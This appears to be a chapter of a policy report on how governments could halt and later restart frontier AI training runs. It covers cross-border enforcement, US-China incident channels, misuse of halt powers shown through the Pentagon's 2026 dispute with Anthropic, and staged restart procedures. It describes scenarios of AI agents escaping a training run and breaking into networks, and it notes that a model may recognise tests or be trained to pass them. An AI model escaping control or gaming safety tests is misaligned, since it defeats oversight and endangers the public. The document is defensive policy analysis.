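A government can usually stop only the machines on its own territory. Suppose a developer is training a model on 60,000 chips in Texas and 40,000 in Britain. The run would take 29 days at full speed, but on day 10 British ministers order the British chips to stop. If the developer uses software like Meta's, which lets a run continue after part of the cluster fails, the Texas chips can carry on at 60 percent of the original speed. The remaining 19 days of work then take about 32, so the British order only delays the model by about 13 days.

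Splitting pretraining across an ocean is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because the copies of the model that attempt tasks can run in a different country from the training job. If the country with the training job stops it, those copies may keep running and using their tools, even if they are the main source of danger.

Foreign ownership can also complicate a halt. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. A British order could make the London staff stop work, but colleagues in California with a copy of the checkpoint could resume the run. An American order to Alphabet would probably work better, because a parent company can instruct its subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act would expressly bind a developer's affiliates.

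Two governments may also give opposite orders. Since 2021, China's Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid companies there from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A Chinese subsidiary that received an American halt order might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Even friendly governments could disagree, for instance if one wanted to stop an attack and the other wanted to keep tracing it.

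People in countries with no role in the decision may also lose a service. On June 12, the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable. Four days later, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, cited the cutoff as evidence that a foreign decision could disrupt British public services, according to Hansard.

Existing arrangements help a little. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, each member country has a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests, such as preserving data before someone deletes it. The United States and Britain are members, but China is not. The network is for criminal investigations and has no power to stop a computation. Governments could set up a similar network for AI, perhaps with some of the same duty officers.

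The United States could also use chip export licences to prepare for halts abroad. Many foreign buyers need an American licence for advanced chips, and the US government could require each of them to have a tested way to stop a training run and a contact who can be reached by phone at any hour. Host governments might dislike the condition, but it would be easier to negotiate before the chips arrived than during an emergency.

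### How a rival might read a halt

If the US government halted a leading developer's training run for two weeks, officials in Beijing might see weakness and tell Chinese developers to speed up. They might also suspect that the safety pause was a cover for moving the project to a secret military site. Satellite images could show that activity at a data centre had dropped, but not why.

The most dangerous misunderstanding would involve escaped agents. If agents from an American training run broke into Chinese power companies, Washington would tell Beijing that nobody had sent them, but an attacker would say the same. A halt could support the American account, because it would be odd to attack somebody and then shut down the weapon, but Beijing might think the shutdown was part of a deception.

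A useful first message would therefore contain information China could check. It could include the addresses of machines the agents had reached, samples of the commands they were running and instructions for blocking them. It should also include what the government had stopped and for how long. China could then compare the message with its own logs within hours.

There is a precedent from the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that the American aircraft flying toward the area were going to help the ship. The Soviets could see aircraft taking off, and the message meant they did not have to guess why.

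If officials tell a rival country about a halt, they also reveal that it has a chance to catch up. The risk is small for a three-day halt, because the rival gains three days at most. Officials would have more reason to keep quiet about a halt of several months. If the emergency is a theft of weights and the rival is the suspected thief, they should probably not tell it about the halt until they have secured whatever was not stolen.

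### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a line for such messages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026, and officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue and notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

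The two governments announced the result after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next round of talks was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which match closely except that the American side uses "SI" for AI. Each describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, and an agreement "to establish" a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

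The quoted wording does not define an incident, name the office that would answer, or set a deadline for replying. It also does not commit either government to reporting anything. An American official who found escaped agents in a Chinese network could try the channel, but the Chinese government would have no stated duty to report agents moving from China into American networks.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control. This difference may matter less in an emergency than it seems, since neither leader would want foreign agents in his country's power grid.

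Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control," according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. None of these statements of principle specifies whom a duty officer should call in an emergency.

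### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines and no common definition of unacceptable risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

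The companies' commitments to warn others may be more useful than the governments', because developers will usually know first. OpenAI has promised to warn others if it has another breakout, though its own government has made no such promise. But a company might not be free to speak if officials wanted to keep a provisional order secret. The U.S. government and the companies should agree in advance on a short warning that a developer can always send, perhaps limited to the addresses and methods of escaped agents.

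### Calls that nobody answered

Governments that have a hotline may not use it in a crisis. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. The two countries had set up a hotline between their presidents three years earlier, but American diplomats spent hours phoning Chinese officials without an answer, and about twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador.

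In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung in empty rooms.

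The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may have been unable to speak until their leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023, they stayed silent to send a message. Better equipment would not have prevented either silence. But an AI incident gives the other side a stronger reason to answer, because escaped agents may be damaging its networks too, and a practical warning is easier to accept than a demand for an apology.

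*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking." Operators at each end of the Moscow hotline sent test messages around the clock, so they would quickly notice if the line broke or the other end was unstaffed. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing could start that habit with a daily test. The two governments could also let their duty officers acknowledge a warning and pass on technical details without first getting permission.

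## Preventing misuse and deciding when to restart

A government that can halt a training run within hours can also halt one for a bad reason, or keep it halted long after the danger has passed. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence on how officials might misuse such a power. The 2010 ban on deepwater oil drilling shows how hard it can be to restart an activity the government has stopped.

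### The argument that a halt power invites abuse

A president could use a halt to punish a company whose chief executive criticises him, or to help its competitors catch up. Most seriously, he could offer to lift the halt in exchange for control over the model, such as the right to use it for surveillance.

The threat of a halt might work even if no order is issued. A 45-day halt could use up half of a three-month lead, and a judge who later ruled for the company could not restore the lost time. A chief executive might therefore give in after one phone call, leaving no order for a judge to review.

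Safety would also be a convenient excuse, because the evidence may be secret and the harm would not have happened yet. And a president might want to control a frontier model more than most other things he can regulate. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints.

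Supporters of a halt statute reply that a president without one can still act under vaguer laws with fewer limits, such as the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. A statute could at least require evidence, set a deadline and let a judge review the order. But these limits help only if officials obey them or courts enforce them. In the Pentagon case, officials skipped some of the legal limits and two courts disagreed about the rest.

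### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. These were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

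On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk," a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

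Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The designation did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public, but the company told the court that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

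The Pentagon reasonably worried that a model failing during military operations could put service members' lives at risk, as a Justice Department lawyer told judges in May (WTOP, *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. These concerns would be a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. They are not a reason to make a contractor with no military use for Claude drop it too.

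### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and violated the first law, section 3252 of the military code. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which ones he had considered. The government also changed its explanation. In mid-March an under secretary warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates. The day after the designation, the same official had emailed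 Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin relied partly on the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. The majority read the word to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deliberate, deceptive subversion. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting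 in court arguments* (2026).

The courts disagree partly because section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 law to "any person." But the appeals court also found no violation of Anthropic's free speech or due process rights, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, so the two rulings also conflict on the Constitution.

Neither ruling is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20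 that it would probably rehear this one. The government's appeal in the California case was still pending in October. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the purchases that the 2018 law covers, while Lin's ruling blocks the president's government-wide ban.

### What the dispute means for a halt law

The fear of abuse is realistic. An administration used a national security power against Anthropic, an American company, during a contract negotiation in which it wanted more control over how the military could use the company's model. Lin found that the motive was retaliation. Even on the appeals court's view, which was more favorable to the government, the law let the secretary do this without showing that Anthropic was hostile.

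The reply is also partly right, since the lack of a halt statute protected nobody. But the laws Hegseth used had limits, and he skipped several required steps. Those limits mattered only because Anthropic could enforce them in court. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court might well refuse to suspend a halt for the same reason if a developer challenged it during a real emergency.

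A halt statute would not have prevented the designation either. Even the FRONTIER Act's clause making its order the only route covers limits on a developer's work because of catastrophic risk, not decisions about what the Pentagon buys. But Congress could learn from the case in drafting one:

- The law should require a finding about what a model did or can do, and should state that public criticism or a refused contract is never a ground for a halt.
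- The government should have to defend an order with the evidence it had when the official signed. It could use later evidence to support a new order, but not to rescue the old one.
- An official who skips notice because there is no time should have to explain the urgency to a judge within days.
- The official should have to say whether other developers' models pose the same danger and, if so, why the order covers only one company.

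Officials should also avoid announcing more than they have ordered. Hegseth posted that contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, a contractor who had read only the post might have ended its business with Anthropic.

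On balance, a narrow statute seems safer than none, but much of its value would depend on how willing judges are to question national security claims.

### Emergencies that never end

An expiry date is meant to make officials either justify a halt again or lift it, but the history of national emergencies shows that this can easily fail.

Before 1976, declared US emergencies had no end date. A Senate committee found in 1973 that four were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that together they gave the president about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Both chambers are also supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months.

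President Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. The emergency President Bush declared after the September 11 attacks has also lasted over twenty years. Congress mostly ignored the requirement to review emergencies every six months. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden had already planned to let it expire a month later.

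A president can renew a national emergency by publishing a short notice in the Federal Register, without new evidence or anyone else's agreement. Ending an emergency can do harm, because many sanctions depend on one and would lapse with it. Many renewals are therefore defensible, but they are weak evidence that the original danger still exists.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter, since each 90-day renewal would need a new finding that a court could review. But the same Secretary would make every finding, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Congress could require evidence gathered since the last order for each renewal, and a judge's approval for any halt longer than 180 days. A bill that Senator Mike Lee proposed in 2019 would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. A judge seems a better choice than Congress for decisions about halting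 one company, because the company and its competitors would all lobby Congress.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, with oil still pouring out, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water, which idled 33 rigs.

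Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued along with other companies. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22. He found that the government had not explained why the failure of one rig meant all the others were dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. The department had also damaged its credibility with a safety report that implied outside engineers had endorsed the six-month ban. Several of them objected that they had not. The department's inspector general later traced the wording to hurried editing.

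On July 12 Salazar replaced the order with one set to last until November 30, which defined the banned rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth. The new order stopped nearly the same rigs, but Salazar explained it much better, citing doubts about blowout preventers (the devices that should seal a well in an emergency), the lack of equipment to contain a deepwater leak, and a shortage of spill-cleanup ships because they were already busy.

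The drilling regulator then held public meetings on what would make it safe to resume. In late September the department announced new safety rules, which required an engineer to certify the well's design and an independent expert to confirm that the blowout preventer could cut through the drill pipe. Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early, on the condition that each company's chief executive certify that the company had complied with the rules.

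Drilling did not restart as soon as Salazar lifted the moratorium, because companies still had to prove that they could contain a leak, and the equipment took months to prepare. On February 28, 2011, almost twenty weeks later, the regulator approved the first well of the kind the moratorium had stopped. Oil companies called the delay a "permitorium." Feldman held the department in contempt for replacing the order he had blocked, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012.

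Feldman's ruling came 25 days after the order and pushed the government to write a better one, which is a good argument for early court review. A halt may look arbitrary if it covers every company, as Salazar's did, or like revenge if it targets only one, as Hegseth's did. The government can avoid both problems by naming the feature that makes a training run dangerous and applying the order to every run that has it.

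Restarting an AI run will be harder in one respect, because experts could inspect a blowout preventer, but nobody has an equally settled test of whether a model will act against its developer's intentions. A halt that lasted until somebody proved the model safe might never end, so the conditions for restarting should concern the fault that caused the halt.

### A procedure for restarting

Officials should state in the order what the developer must do to have it lifted. A useful condition would require the developer to find out how the agents reached the internet, close that route and show that they can't use it again. "Make the model safe" is too vague for a developer to meet or a judge to apply. Officials should not use the order to demand anything unrelated to the danger, such as military access. When Commerce lifted its controls in June, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's fix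 had been enough on its own or whether its other promises had mattered too.

During a provisional order, the government should have to show why the run must stay stopped. After a full finding, the developer should have to show that it has met the conditions for restarting, because it has the logs, the weights and the engineers. Officials should then answer within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, and if they refuse, they should name the condition that the developer has not met. Someone other than the official who signed the halt should review the application, since that official may be reluctant to decide that the order is no longer necessary.

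An independent tester, whom the developer did not choose, should first reproduce the failure on the checkpoint preserved under the order. If the test doesn't reveal the fault there, a clean result on the repaired model is little evidence that the fault is fixed. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the failure occurred. Suppose the original agents broke out in 1 of every 100 attempts. An unrepaired model would then get through 300 attempts without a breakout only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 clean attempts would be good evidence of a repair. If they broke out once in 10,000 attempts, the tester would need about 30,000 clean attempts for equally good evidence. The tester should keep some tests secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them. Since a model may recognise that it is being tested, the developer should also have to explain what caused the fault.

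The run could then resume in stages. The minimum times below are guesses that a real exercise could improve.

| What may run | What the developer must show before the next stage | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a small part of the cluster, with no outside connections | The fault has not returned | 1 day |
| Training on the whole cluster, still offline | The monitors work, and outside evaluators can read the logs | 3 days |
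| Training with tools and approved connections | No agent has gained access that nobody gave it | 7 days |
| Internal use, then release | The latest checkpoint passes the same tests | Depends on the tests |

The developer may also need to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared. Repeating a week of training on 100,000 chips would cost about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the developer will probably argue for a later checkpoint. The tester can help settle this by running the same test on several checkpoints to find out when the fault began.

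Within a month of the restart, the government should publish what evidence it had, who signed the order, what the tests found and what the developer changed. It can leave out details that would help an attacker. It should also publish an account of false alarms, because officials need that record to judge how seriously to take the next alarm.

### When nobody decides

If an order expires unless someone extends it, a dangerous run may restart because a cabinet post is vacant, or because the developer spent six weeks handing over documents slowly. The FRONTIER Act would make this mistake hard to correct, since the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

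If an order instead continues until someone lifts it, officials have little reason to lift it, since they would be blamed far more for a disaster than for a longer halt. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, although repairs took up much of that time. Japan's nuclear plants are a stronger example. After the Fukushima accident, a reactor could restart only with approval from a new regulator and, in practice, the consent of local politicians. Japan ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015.

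Officials can use the same arithmetic to decide when to end a halt as to justify starting one. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, repairs have reduced its chance to 1 percent, and the halt costs $10 million a day. Removing the remaining risk would save at most $10 million on average, which is the cost of one more day. Waiting another month to be certain would cost $300 million. But if the disaster were a pandemic that killed a million people, a 1 percent chance would mean an expected loss of about $100 billion, and the halt should continue.

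If nobody has decided by the deadline whether to extend a halt, a weaker restriction could replace it. The developer could resume training offline on a small part of the cluster, with an outside evaluator present, and a judge would take up the question within a few days. If the halt followed a theft of weights, the fallback would also have to forbid copying any new checkpoint out of the cluster, because even an offline run produces a better model to steal. A missed deadline would then neither put dangerous agents back online nor let an official who was afraid to sign anything keep a company stopped indefinitely.
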